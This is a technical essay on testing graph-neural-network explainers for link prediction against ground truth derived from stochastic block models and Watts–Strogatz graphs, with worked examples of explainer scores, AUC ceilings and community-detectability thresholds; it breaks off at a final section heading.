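# Testing graph explainers against known ground truth on stochastic block models and Watts–Strogatz graphs

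## Why graph explainers are tested on artificial graphs

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes, such as people, atoms or drugs, and the edges that join pairs of them. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, and online services use them to recommend friends and products. An explainer gives each edge or node feature an importance score for how much it contributed to one prediction of a trained GNN. Nobody knows the right scores on real data, so researchers generate graphs from a rule they choose, work out from the rule which edges should matter, and compare the explainer's scores with that answer.

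*Evaluating Link Prediction Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Borile, Perotti and Panisson, 2023) applies this procedure to link prediction, the task of estimating whether two unconnected nodes should be connected. It uses graphs from two standard random models. In a stochastic block model (SBM), each node belongs to a block, and the probability of an edge between two nodes depends on their blocks. A Watts–Strogatz (WS) graph starts as a ring in which each node has edges to its nearest neighbours, and a small share of the edges is then rewired at random.

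### Message passing

Each node in a graph has a list of numbers called its features. In a citation network, where each node is a scientific paper, the features might record which words the paper contains. When researchers have no information about the nodes, they often use one-hot features, which identify each node by a list of zeros with a single 1 in a position reserved for that node.

A GNN turns these features into a more informative vector for each node by message passing. In one layer, every node collects a message from each neighbour, combines the messages, and uses the result to update its own vector. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, write the layer as

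$$z_v^{(k+1)} = \text{UPDATE}\Big(z_v^{(k)},\ \text{AGG}\big(\{\text{MSG}(z_v^{(k)}, z_u^{(k)}) : (u,v)\in E\}\big)\Big)$$

where $E$ is the set of edges, $z_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $k$ layers, and $z_v^{(0)}$ is its feature list. MSG produces the message from neighbour $u$. AGG pools the messages in a way that does not depend on their order, usually a sum, a mean or a maximum. UPDATE typically holds the weights that training adjusts, followed by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

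Architectures differ mainly in how they carry out these steps. A graph convolutional network (GCN) averages the neighbours' vectors and multiplies the result by a learned weight matrix. A graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds the neighbours' vectors to the node's own and passes the sum through a small neural network, which keeps information about the number of neighbours that averaging would lose. A variational graph auto-encoder (VGAE) uses graph convolutions to give each node a probability distribution over vectors, and is trained to rebuild the graph's edges from vectors drawn from these distributions.

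The number of layers limits how far information travels. After two layers, a node's vector depends only on nodes up to two steps away. The nodes and edges that can influence a prediction form its computation graph. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) builds on the observation that this graph and its features fully determine the prediction, so an explainer only has to search within it. For a link between two nodes, *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) uses the union of the two nodes' computation graphs.

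### Predicting a link

Most GNNs for link prediction have two parts. The encoder is the message-passing network, which produces a vector for every node. The decoder compares the vectors of two nodes $i$ and $j$ and returns a score for the link between them. One common decoder takes the inner product and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(z_i \cdot z_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i\cdot z_j}}$$

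Another takes the cosine similarity, $z_i\cdot z_j / (\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert)$, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors.

To train and test such a model, researchers split the graph's edges into a training set and a test set and add pairs of unconnected nodes as negative examples. They leave the test edges out of the graph given to the encoder, because otherwise the input would contain the answers. After training, the explainer takes each test link in turn and scores the remaining edges by how much they contributed to the model's prediction of that link. Borile and colleagues gave all their explainers the same trained model and the same split, so that differences in the scores could come only from the explainers.

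A five-node example from their study illustrates the question. Node *a* has edges to *x*, *y* and *z*, and node *b* has no edges. Each node has two features: (0.5, 0.5) for *a* and *z*, (1, 0) for *b* and *x*, and (0, 1) for *y*. The encoder adds the average of a node's neighbours' features to the node's own, and the decoder is cosine similarity. The model involves no training, so it is a white box whose decision rule anyone can read.

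The vector of *a* is (1, 1) and that of *b* is (1, 0), with a cosine of 0.71. Deleting the edge from *a* to *x* lowers the cosine to 0.51, deleting the edge to *y* raises it to 0.86, and deleting the edge to *z* doesn't change it. So the first edge is evidence for a link between *a* and *b*, the second is evidence against it, and the third is neutral.

### How four explainers score an edge

Borile and colleagues compared four explainers from different families. GNNExplainer gives each edge a mask value between 0 and 1. Integrated Gradients, Deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation give signed scores, positive for an edge that supports the prediction and negative for one that counts against it.

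**GNNExplainer** searches for a small part of the computation graph that is enough to sustain the prediction. Ying and colleagues state the goal as maximising the mutual information between the prediction $Y$ and a subgraph $G_S$ with features $X_S$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S, X=X_S)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is fixed after training, so the task is to find the subgraph that makes the model's prediction least uncertain. Trying every subgraph is infeasible, because 50 edges already allow about $10^{15}$ of them. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge an adjustable number, converts it to a mask value between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, and multiplies the edge by that value. It then runs the model on the masked graph, measures how much probability the original prediction has lost, and adjusts the numbers by gradient descent. One penalty keeps the sum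 of the mask values small, and another pushes each value towards 0 or 1. The final mask values are the importance scores. For a link, the original method learns two masks, one for each endpoint, but Borile and colleagues learned a single mask over both computation graphs.

In the five-node example, this procedure is likely to keep the edge to *x* and push the mask values of the other two toward 0. The edge to *y* pulls *a* away from *b*. The edge to *z* is neutral while all three edges are present, but it dilutes the effect of *x* once the edge to *y* is gone. A mask value near 0 can therefore mean that an edge is either irrelevant or harmful, and the user cannot tell which.

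**Integrated Gradients** repairs a fault in a simpler idea. The gradient of a model's output with respect to an input measures how fast the output changes when the input moves a little, and it seems a natural importance score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed how it can fail with the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the input has plainly raised the output from where it stood at $x=0$. Their remedy is to choose a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, walk in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and add up the gradients along the way:

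$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 over the first half of the walk and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores of all inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

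Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), however, pointed out in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* that if the edges carry no features, or all carry the same ones, no gradient reaches them, even though the presence of an edge is itself information. Software gets round this by giving each edge an artificial weight of 1 and differentiating with respect to that weight. The file *captum.py* in Debian's copy of the GNN library PyTorch Geometric does this. If the walk starts with all weights at zero, they increase together. Applied to the five-node example, with the division by three held fixed while the weights grow, the formula gives +0.16 for the edge to *x*, −0.16 for the edge to *y* and 0 for the edge to *z*. Completeness requires these values to sum to zero because the cosine between *a* and *b* is 0.71 both without *a*'s edges and with all of them.

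The choice of baseline affects what the scores measure. In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020) kept every edge and set all nodes and edges to an "unspecified" type, so their scores measure what the model gains from knowing the types. Scores that start from edge weights of zero measure what it gains from having the edges at all.

**Deconvolution** comes from image recognition, where *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used it to trace activity inside a network back to the pixels that caused it. It computes a gradient but changes the rule at every ReLU. Ordinarily, the backward signal passes through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive during the prediction. Deconvolution ignores that input and passes the signal whenever the signal itself is positive. Captum's *Deconvolution* page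 describes this rule in its documentation for a widely used implementation. Scores can still be negative, because the signal is multiplied by more weights between the last ReLU on its way back and the input, and some of those weights may be negative.

The rule discards information. In the function $f$ above, the signal that reaches the ReLU is −1, so Deconvolution blocks it and gives $x$ a score of zero everywhere, even on the slope. The five-node model contains no ReLU, so Deconvolution reduces to the plain gradient there, with values +0.12, −0.12 and 0. This agrees with the remark by Borile and colleagues that Deconvolution gave a picture similar to Integrated Gradients on this graph. The model therefore does not test how Deconvolution handles ReLUs, the one step that makes the method distinctive.

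**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) treats the model's output as a quantity to share out. It starts with the output score, divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats the division until it reaches the input. If neuron $i$ has activation $x_i$ and a weight $w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$ above it, its contribution is $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$, and its relevance is

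$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 received contributions of 3 and −1. They sum to 2, so the two neurons below get relevances of 1.5 and −0.5. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the network's constant terms absorb. Borile and colleagues took this rule from Baldassarre and Azizpour, whose printed formula keeps only the positive contributions. That formula would give every input the same sign as the output, but their examples show both signs, so they presumably included negative contributions too.

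In a GNN, LRP has to pass relevance back along the paths the messages took. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) describes one way to do this. At each layer, a node's relevance is split between its own earlier vector and the pooled messages, and the messages' share goes back to the neighbours that sent them. An edge's score can then be the sum of the relevance that crosses it at each step. Sundararajan and colleagues identified a theoretical weakness in LRP. Because it works through a network's internal layers, two networks that give the same output for every input can receive different scores.

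### Plausible and wrong

The four methods define importance differently, so they will often give different explanations for the same prediction. Choosing between them by how plausible their explanations look is risky. For example, Baldassarre and Azizpour trained a GNN to predict how well organic molecules dissolve in water, and LRP assigned positive relevance to the hydroxyl groups and negative relevance to the aromatic rings. This agrees with chemistry, but the network may have reached its prediction another way. A method that highlighted hydroxyl groups regardless of what the network computed would look just as plausible. Conversely, an explanation that looks absurd may accurately describe a model that has learned something absurd.

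Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for an experiment to validate Integrated Gradients. One existing test for image models asks people to draw a box around the object and measures how much of the score falls inside. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, some of the score fell on the leaf, which may be a good clue that the object is a butterfly. They concluded that no test they could think of separated a faulty explainer from a faulty model or from the side effects of altering the input, so they argued from axioms instead.

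Human judgement is even harder with graphs, since few people have intuitions about which edges in a network of thousands should matter. A database of drug interactions records that two drugs interact, but not which other known interactions should have led anyone to expect it. But Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues stressed that graphs have an advantage over photographs, because it is easy to invent a graph task that is hard enough to be interesting and whose correct attribution a computer can work out.

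### From planted houses to generated links

The first such tasks for GNN explainers date from 2019. Baldassarre and Azizpour simulated an infection, in which a sick node infects its neighbours unless they are immune or the contact is only virtual. This rule determines which neighbour caused an infection, so they could check whether an explainer identified it. When a healthy node had two sick neighbours, either one was enough to infect it. They tried three explainers on a network that pooled messages by taking the maximum, and in this case all three identified only one of the two neighbours. They examined such cases individually and did not compute a score.

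Ying and colleagues did compute one, and later datasets followed the pattern of theirs. The best known, BA-Shapes, starts from a random graph of 300 nodes grown by the Barabási–Albert method, in which new nodes are more likely to attach to nodes that already have many edges. Ying and colleagues attached 80 "houses", five-node motifs shaped like a square with a roof, to randomly chosen nodes and added random edges as noise. The GNN has to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as not in a house. For a node inside a house, the edges of the house are the correct explanation. This gives a ground-truth mask, a yes-or-no label for every edge, and the explainer does well if it scores the "yes" edges above the rest.

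By this measure, GNNExplainer beat a gradient method and a method based on attention weights by 17.1% on average. The margin reached 43.0% on a dataset with three-by-three grids attached to a tree. The test favoured GNNExplainer because, on the synthetic graphs, Ying and colleagues limited the explanation to the size of the correct answer, which no user would know in practice. Other groups, including Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, soon adopted the datasets, but later critics doubted that a network needs the whole house to get the label right.

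All of these tasks concern the label of a node or of a whole graph. When Borile and colleagues turned to link prediction, they found that explanations for it had not been systematically evaluated. Motifs also suit link prediction poorly, because the thing to explain is an edge and the explanation is itself made of edges. They therefore used the rule that generates the graph as the reason for a link. In an SBM, a link should exist if its two endpoints belong to the same block, and in a WS graph, if it closes a triangle. They excluded from the evaluation the few edges that arise by chance in either model, since no rule accounts for them, and used one-hot node features, which contain no information about blocks or triangles. On these graphs they could count hits and misses for all four explainers, and Integrated Gradients performed best overall.

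### Two senses of ground truth

An answer worked out from a graph's generator is correct about the data, but it may not be correct about the model, which is what explainers are meant to explain. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction for tabular data in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using two versions of the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result.

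Chen and colleagues use a bank loan as an example of when an explanation should be true to the model. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, and only changing inputs that the bank's formula uses can help. They trained a model on real loan records to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by importance, and reset the top ones to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when features were ranked by the version of the Shapley value that credits only features the model uses.

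Chen and colleagues used cancer research as their example of a case where an explanation should be true to the data. A biologist who asks which genes govern the response to a drug uses the model only as a tool for finding them. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. They then fitted a linear model of a kind that tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. The version that spreads credit over correlated genes, including ones the model passed over, recovered more of the 40 than the other version did.

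The same two senses apply to graphs. A mask that marks edges within the block as important is true to the data, because it follows from how the SBM graph was generated. The signs of the three edges in the five-node example are true to the model, because they follow from arithmetic that Borile and colleagues wrote down themselves. PyTorch Geometric offers the choice as a setting, and its *torch_geometric.explain* page distinguishes explanations of the "model" from explanations of the "phenomenon" that the model is meant to predict.

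For a trained network, the two kinds of answer match if the network has learned the generator's rule. Borile and colleagues explicitly assume that it has, given enough training data. High accuracy is not enough to confirm this. *AttributionLab* (2023) argues that a model can label every example in a dataset correctly without having learned the process that produced the labels. In a later paper that does not use planted answers, Nerini, Perotti and colleagues argue that a model may have learned patterns other than the ones people had in mind, and that an explanation should then reflect what the model learned.

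## Stochastic block models: shared membership as the reason for a link

Holland, Laskey and Leinhardt introduced the stochastic block model in 1983, and statisticians have since used it to describe networks that fall into communities. Once every node has its block, the generator decides for each pair of nodes, independently of all other pairs, whether to draw an edge. Kawamoto and Kabashima (2017), in *Cross-validation estimate of the number of clusters in a network*, write $\gamma_\sigma$ for the share of nodes in block $\sigma$, and $\omega_{\sigma\sigma'}$ for the probability of an edge between a node in $\sigma$ and a node in $\sigma'$. A common simpler version has blocks of equal size and only two probabilities:

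$$P(A_{ij}=1)=\begin{cases}p_{\text{in}} & \text{if } b_i=b_j\\ p_{\text{out}} & \text{if } b_i\neq b_j\end{cases}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ have an edge, and $b_i$ is the block of node $i$. Sharing a block makes an edge more likely if $p_{\text{in}} > p_{\text{out}}$ and less likely if $p_{\text{in}} < p_{\text{out}}$.

Because the draws are independent, the graph's other edges do not directly affect whether $i$ and $j$ have an edge. They matter only as evidence about the hidden blocks. Kawamoto and Kabashima therefore predict links in two steps. They estimate the blocks of both nodes from the rest of the graph, then look up the edge probability for those blocks.

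$$P(A_{ij}=1\mid \text{rest}) = \sum_{\sigma,\sigma'} \omega_{\sigma\sigma'}\,P(b_i=\sigma,\ b_j=\sigma'\mid \text{rest})$$

The reason for a link in an SBM is a hidden property that two nodes share, so the researcher has to decide which edges represent it, whereas in BA-Shapes the explanation is already an identifiable set of edges.

### From the rule to a mask

Borile and colleagues test explainers only on links within a block, but they do not specify which edges the mask marks as important for a given test link. Presumably, an edge counts if both its ends lie in the block that the link's two nodes share, which fits a remark in the paper about "numerous true positives" in a block. They also give no block sizes or link probabilities when describing the experiment, so what follows uses an invented graph.

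In a graph with two blocks of 50 nodes, $p_{\text{in}}=0.2$ and $p_{\text{out}}=0.02$, each block contains $50\times 49/2=1{,}225$ pairs of nodes, and about 245 of them are linked. Of the $50\times 50=2{,}500$ pairs that span the two blocks, about 50 are linked.

| Pairs of nodes | Pairs | Expected edges | Expected non-edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same block | 2,450 | 490 | 1,960 |
| Different blocks | 2,500 | 50 | 2,450 |
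| All | 4,950 | 540 | 4,410 |

For a test link in the first block, the mask marks about 245 edges as important and 295 as unimportant. Some of these lie outside the computation graph, which in a two-layer GNN consists of the edges that touch either endpoint or one of the endpoints' neighbours. The computation graph has on average about 150 edges inside the block and 40 elsewhere, so roughly four in five of the edges the model can use count as important. An explainer that selected ten edges, all correct, would reach a sensitivity of 10/150, or 7%. Even a much narrower mask, with only the same-block edges at the two endpoints, would contain about 19 edges.

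Most of these edges are redundant. Suppose we know the block of every node except $i$. An edge from $i$ to a node in the first block is ten times as likely if $i$ is in the first block as if it is in the second (0.2 against 0.02), so each such edge multiplies the odds that $i$ is in the first block by ten. Two of them turn even odds into 100 to 1, and a typical node has about ten. A method that looks for a small sufficient subgraph can therefore stop after a few edges, and a yes-or-no mask cannot show that any three of the ten would be enough. Borile and colleagues attribute GNNExplainer's poor sensitivity on SBM graphs to its sparse masks.

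### The best possible link predictor

The rule is only probabilistic, and four out of five same-block pairs in the example have no edge. Leaving the 50 cross-block edges out of the test removes the smaller group of exceptions, but the 1,960 unconnected same-block pairs remain. If negative examples are drawn at random, 44% of them are such pairs. The training data therefore contains many pairs to which the generator gives the same link probability, some labelled as links and others as non-links.

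This limits how well any model can do. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen link gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-link, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A predictor that knows the blocks can do no better than give all same-block pairs one score and all other pairs a lower one. The share of links that lie inside a block is 490/540, or 0.907, and the share of non-links is 1,960/4,410, or 0.444. The best possible AUC is then

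$$0.907\times 0.556+\tfrac12\,(0.907\times 0.444+0.093\times 0.556)\approx 0.73$$

The first product is the chance that the link lies inside a block and the non-link does not. The bracket covers the ties.

Published formulas give similar values. *Stacking Models for Nearly Optimal Link Prediction in Complex Networks* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2019) derives an upper limit of $(2k-1)/2k$ for sparse graphs with $k$ equal blocks and almost no edges between them, which is 0.75 for two blocks, 0.875 for four and 0.98 for 32. *Consistencies and inconsistencies between model selection and link prediction in networks* (Vallès-Català, Peixoto and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula that allows for cross-block edges. With two blocks, it reduces to $\tfrac14+\tfrac{f}{2}$, where $f$ is the share of edges inside blocks, and gives 0.70 for the example. This is slightly low because the formula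 assumes a graph so sparse that edges join a negligible share of same-block pairs.

Judging whether a model was trained well requires knowing this ceiling. A GNN that scored 0.72 on the example graph would have learned nearly everything there is to learn, but it would look like a failure next to the AUCs of 0.88 to 0.95 that the models of Borile and colleagues reached on real networks. A score of 0.85 would be suspicious, and the first thing to check would be whether test edges had leaked into the encoder's input. Small test sets make the comparison less precise. With a tenth of the edges held out (54 links against 54 non-links), even the perfect predictor's AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.04 from sampling alone.

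Vlaskin and Altmann (2024), in *Synthetic graphs for link prediction benchmarking*, argue for such ceilings using graphs they designed. Each graph has several communities with a regular internal pattern, such as a lattice, and some "bridge" nodes that connect to the communities at random. The design is simple enough that they could calculate the highest AUC any method could reach. They tested four methods, including GraphSage, a GNN. When they enlarged the lattices, GraphSage's AUC fell but the ceiling did not change, so the task as a whole had not become less predictable. They suggest that their fixed training settings may have suited the larger graphs less well.

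An AUC close to the ceiling does not establish that a model has found the planted blocks, though a low one can reveal that training went wrong. Vallès-Català and colleagues generated graphs from a plain SBM, then fitted both a plain SBM and a degree-corrected one, which has an extra parameter for each node's tendency to form edges. The degree-corrected model got the higher AUC, even though the plain SBM had generated the data. When an edge is missing, the plain model slightly underestimates the density between the two blocks concerned, so it ranks the missing edge below many non-edges that are just as likely. Noise in the extra parameters breaks up these near-ties. On one of Vlaskin and Altmann's lattice graphs, a fitted SBM split each planted community in two and predicted links better than it would have with the communities intact.

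### Blocks too faint to detect

The ceiling assumes a predictor that knows the blocks. A GNN has to infer them, and if $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are too close together, the edges do not contain enough evidence. The theory deals with sparse graphs, in which the average number of neighbours stays constant as the number of nodes $n$ grows. The probabilities then have the form $p_{\text{in}}=c_{\text{in}}/n$ and $p_{\text{out}}=c_{\text{out}}/n$. According to *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (2022), this case became a major object of research after a 2011 physics paper by Decelle, Krzakala, Moore and Zdeborová. For two equal blocks, the condition for detecting them is

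$$|c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}|>2\sqrt{c},\qquad c=\frac{c_{\text{in}}+c_{\text{out}}}{2}$$

where $c$ is the average number of neighbours. Detection here means labelling the nodes better than chance, which is much less than labelling them all correctly.

The example graph has $c_{\text{in}}=20$, $c_{\text{out}}=2$ and $c=11$. The difference is 18 and the threshold is about 6.6, so the blocks are easy to detect. If the probabilities change to 0.14 and 0.08, the average stays at 11 but the difference drops to 6, below the threshold. About 63% of the edges still lie inside blocks, but in a large graph with these averages, no method can recover the blocks from the edges. Below the information-theoretic threshold, no algorithm can label the nodes better than chance, or even reliably tell the graph from one with no blocks (Banks, Moore and colleagues, 2016, *Information-theoretic thresholds for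 community detection in sparse networks*).

A researcher could still write down a mask for such a graph, since the generator records the blocks. The mask would mark about 170 edges in each block as important. But no model trained on the graph alone could have based its predictions on the blocks, so the mask is not valid ground truth, and an explainer would lose points for describing the model accurately.

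Holding out test edges can push a graph below the threshold, as Vallès-Català and colleagues warn. Suppose $c_{\text{in}}=14.5$ and $c_{\text{out}}=7.5$. The difference of 7 just exceeds the threshold of 6.6. Moving a random fifth of the edges to the test set lowers the difference to 5.6 and the threshold to 5.9. The check therefore has to use the training graph. The original example would stay above the threshold until about 86% of its edges were removed.

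The formula is exact only for very large sparse graphs. For denser ones, *Universal Phase Transition in Community Detectability under a Stochastic Block Model* (2014) derives a different threshold. Two communities stay detectable until $p_{\text{out}}$ reaches $\sqrt{p_1p_2}$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the link probabilities inside each community. If $p_1 = p_2$, almost any gap between the inside and outside probabilities makes the communities detectable in a large graph. A graph of 100 nodes fits neither limit exactly, so $2\sqrt{c}$ is only a guide there, and a design should exceed it by a comfortable margin.

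Even above the threshold, software can fail to find the blocks. In one of their graphs, Vlaskin and Altmann found that their SBM-fitting software had missed the planted communities, even though these had a lower description length, the quantity the software tries to minimize, than the communities it returned (21,478.5 against 21,560.8). Ghasemian and colleagues add that finding the blocks can be computationally hard even where it is possible in principle.

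### Adding node features

The threshold applies when edges are the only evidence of block membership. One-hot features add no such evidence, but this doesn't settle whether a GNN can learn the blocks from node identities. In the contextual SBM, each node also has features that depend on its block, usually with noise. Shi, Pan and colleagues (2024) used this model in *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* to work out how the error of a simple GCN depends on the noise in the graph, the noise in the features and the share of nodes with known labels.

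They also found that more labels can make the test error worse, and that this effect is stronger when the data are noisy. Their task was to label nodes, so the result does not carry over directly to links, but it is still a reason for caution about Borile and colleagues' assumption that a model with enough training data reflects the generator's rule.

Informative features can make it possible to recover the blocks in a graph that is below the threshold. If each node has a single yes-or-no feature that matches its block 80% of the time, a model that ignores the edges will label 80% of the nodes correctly, however faint the blocks are in the graph. Features can also help predict whether two nodes are linked when their edges provide little information. *Stochastic Block Models with Multiple Continuous Attributes* (2018) describes a method that fits blocks to edges and attributes together. To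 score a pair, the method finds the most common block among each node's three nearest neighbours and looks up the fitted link probability for those two blocks.

But the same features weaken the case for a mask over edges. Suppose the feature in the example graph matched the block every time. A model could then reach the ceiling of 0.73 without using any edges, while the mask would still mark about 150 edges in its computation graph as important. If the feature were right 80% of the time, the best predictor would use both features and edges, and each edge's importance would depend on how much could already be inferred from the features. The one-hot features that Borile and colleagues chose avoid this problem, but they leave the edges as the only evidence about the blocks.

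## Watts–Strogatz graphs: closed triangles as the reason for a link

An SBM graph has structure only at the scale of its blocks, and the edges inside a block are random. *Metrics for graph comparison* (Wills and Meyer, 2020) describes the WS graph as the opposite, with no communities and a random appearance at large scale, but orderly neighbourhoods full of triangles. A few nearby edges are therefore the reason for a link in a WS graph, so the mask is much smaller than for an SBM graph.

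Watts and Strogatz proposed the model in 1998. It starts with $n$ nodes in a ring and connects each one to its $K$ nearest neighbours on each side, so every node has $2K$ neighbours. It then goes round the ring and, with probability $\beta$, moves the far end of each node's $K$ clockwise edges, one edge at a time, to a random node. Even at $\beta=1$ the result is not quite a random graph. Barrat and Weigt point out in *On the properties of small-world network models* that each node keeps the near end of its $K$ clockwise edges, so no node has fewer than $K$ neighbours. Some authors, including Wills and Meyer, use $k$ for the total number of neighbours, so their $k=4$ is $K=2$ here.

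### Clustering in the ring

The clustering coefficient measures how common triangles are. It is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that have an edge between them. Number the nodes around the ring and let $K=2$. Node 0 then has the neighbours −2, −1, 1 and 2, which form six pairs. Three of these pairs have an edge (−2 with −1, −1 with 1, and 1 with 2), so the coefficient is 0.5. For any $K$, Barrat and Weigt count $3K(K-1)/2$ edges among the $K(2K-1)$ pairs of neighbours, which gives

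$$C(0)=\frac{3(K-1)}{2(2K-1)}$$

When $K=1$, the graph is a plain ring with no triangles, so the coefficient is zero. A test based on triangles therefore needs $K\geq 2$. As $K$ grows, the coefficient rises towards 0.75 but never reaches it.

A triangle survives rewiring only if all three of its edges stay in place, so

$$C(\beta)\approx C(0)\,(1-\beta)^3$$

Barrat and Weigt found only very small departures from this formula in simulations with 50 to 8,000 nodes. For $K=2$ and $\beta=0.1$, the formula gives a clustering coefficient of 0.36.

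### From triangles to a mask

Borile and colleagues expect a link between nodes $i$ and $j$ in a WS graph when it would close a triangle, which requires $i$ and $j$ to have a common neighbour $c$. The important edges are then those joining $c$ to $i$ and $j$, for every common neighbour $c$. The paper does not define the mask edge by edge, but this reading fits its illustration of a WS explanation, which highlights the nodes that complete the triangle. It also gives no values for $K$ or $\beta$, so the examples below use an invented ring with $K=2$.

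Nodes 0 and 1 share the neighbours −1 and 2, so the mask for a link between them has four edges. Nodes 0 and 2 share only node 1, so their mask has two. The mask in the SBM example had about 245. In a two-layer GNN, the computation graph has 14 edges for the link from 0 to 1 and 16 for the link from 0 to 2, not counting the link itself. On average, about a fifth of these edges are important, compared with four fifths in the SBM. A method that favours small masks therefore has fewer important edges to miss, and Borile and colleagues attribute GNNExplainer's ability to match the other methods on WS graphs to the sparse explanation.

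### A GNN that counts common neighbours

A single GNN layer is enough to compute the triangle rule. Suppose the encoder adds the features of a node and its neighbours:

$$h_i = x_i+\sum_{u\in N(i)}x_u$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of $i$. With one-hot features, $h_i$ has a 1 in the positions of $i$ and its neighbours and a 0 everywhere else. The inner product of two such vectors counts the positions where both have a 1:

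$$h_i\cdot h_j = |N(i)\cap N(j)| + 2A_{ij}$$

The term $2A_{ij}$ appears because two linked nodes each occur in the other's vector. For an unlinked pair, the term is zero and the score equals the number of common neighbours. Applying a sigmoid to the score would change the values but not their order.

The effect of deleting an edge follows directly. If $i$ loses its edge to a common neighbour $c$, the 1 for $c$ disappears from $h_i$ and the score drops by one. If $i$ loses its edge to a node that is not a neighbour of $j$, the 1 that disappears was facing a 0 in $h_j$, so the score stays the same. An edge that touches neither $i$ nor $j$ never entered the calculation. The edges whose deletion matters are exactly the ones in the triangle mask, so for this model the mask is true to the model. (Deletion is also the basis on which Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025), in *A True-to-the-model Benchmark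 for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, define important edges for a hand-set model.)

This encoder is a one-layer GIN whose small neural network passes its input through unchanged, and GIN is one of the two architectures Borile and colleagues used. Dong, Guo and Chawla (2023) had already published a closely related result in *Pure Message Passing Can Estimate Common Neighbor for Link Prediction*. They sum over each node's neighbours, excluding the node itself, and get the number of common neighbours for both linked and unlinked pairs. They also explain why the one-hot features matter. A GNN gives identical vectors to nodes in identical surroundings unless something distinguishes them. In an unrewired ring all surroundings are identical, so without node identities every pair would get the same score.

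A graph network that can compute the rule won't necessarily learn it in training. Dong and colleagues trained a GCN and GraphSage to output the number of common neighbours of a pair of nodes, on eight graphs without node features, using random vectors as node identities. Both did better than always guessing the average but much worse than SEAL, which labels the surrounding nodes by their distance from the pair before passing messages.

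The exact match with the mask also depends on having one layer. If a second layer repeats the same sum, the score of an unlinked pair becomes

$$6\,(A^2)_{ij}+4\,(A^3)_{ij}+(A^4)_{ij}$$

where $(A^m)_{ij}$ is the number of walks of $m$ steps from $i$ to $j$. An edge on a three-step route between the two nodes now affects the score, although the triangle mask marks it as unimportant unless it also leads to a common neighbour. The two-layer model still gives most weight to common neighbours, but its ground truth is no longer a clean yes or no.

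### Where the triangle rule departs from the generator

Before rewiring, the generator links two nodes if they are at most $K$ steps apart on the ring, whether or not the link closes a triangle. This produces many triangles but also many open paths. When the clustering coefficient is 0.5, an edge closes half of the paths that connect two nodes through a shared neighbour.

For an unrewired ring of 100 nodes with $K=2$, the pairs divide as follows.

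| Steps apart on the ring | Linked? | Common neighbours | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2 | 100 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | No | 2 | 100 |
| 4 | No | 1 | 100 |
| 5 or more | No | 0 | 4,550 |

Nodes 0 and 3 have two common neighbours, nodes 1 and 2, but no edge between them. Nodes 0 and 2 are linked and have only node 1 as a common neighbour. A model that counts common neighbours therefore ranks the unlinked pair above the linked one.

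A larger $K$ doesn't help. If two nodes are $d$ steps apart on the ring, with $d$ at most $2K$, then $2K+1-d$ nodes lie within $K$ steps of both. For an unlinked pair, these are all common neighbours. For a linked pair, they include the two nodes themselves, which leaves $2K-1-d$ common neighbours. The nearest unlinked pair therefore shares $K$ neighbours, and the farthest linked pair shares only $K-1$.

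The term $2A_{ij}$ in the score makes up for exactly this loss, but only if the link being predicted is in the encoder's input. With all edges left in the input, pairs one, two, three and four steps apart score 4, 3, 2 and 1. This ranking is perfect only because the input contains the links to be predicted. When each linked pair loses its own edge, as a fair test requires, the scores are 2, 1, 2 and 1. A model trained with its training links in the input can learn to put the cut-off between 2 and 3, and would then reject every held-out link.

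A second layer of plain sums makes the ranking worse. Linked pairs one and two steps apart score 38 and 25 when their own edge is left out, while unlinked pairs three and four steps apart score 52 and 35. A trained network could weight its inputs differently, so these scores don't establish a limit on what GNNs can do.

### Random negatives hide the difference

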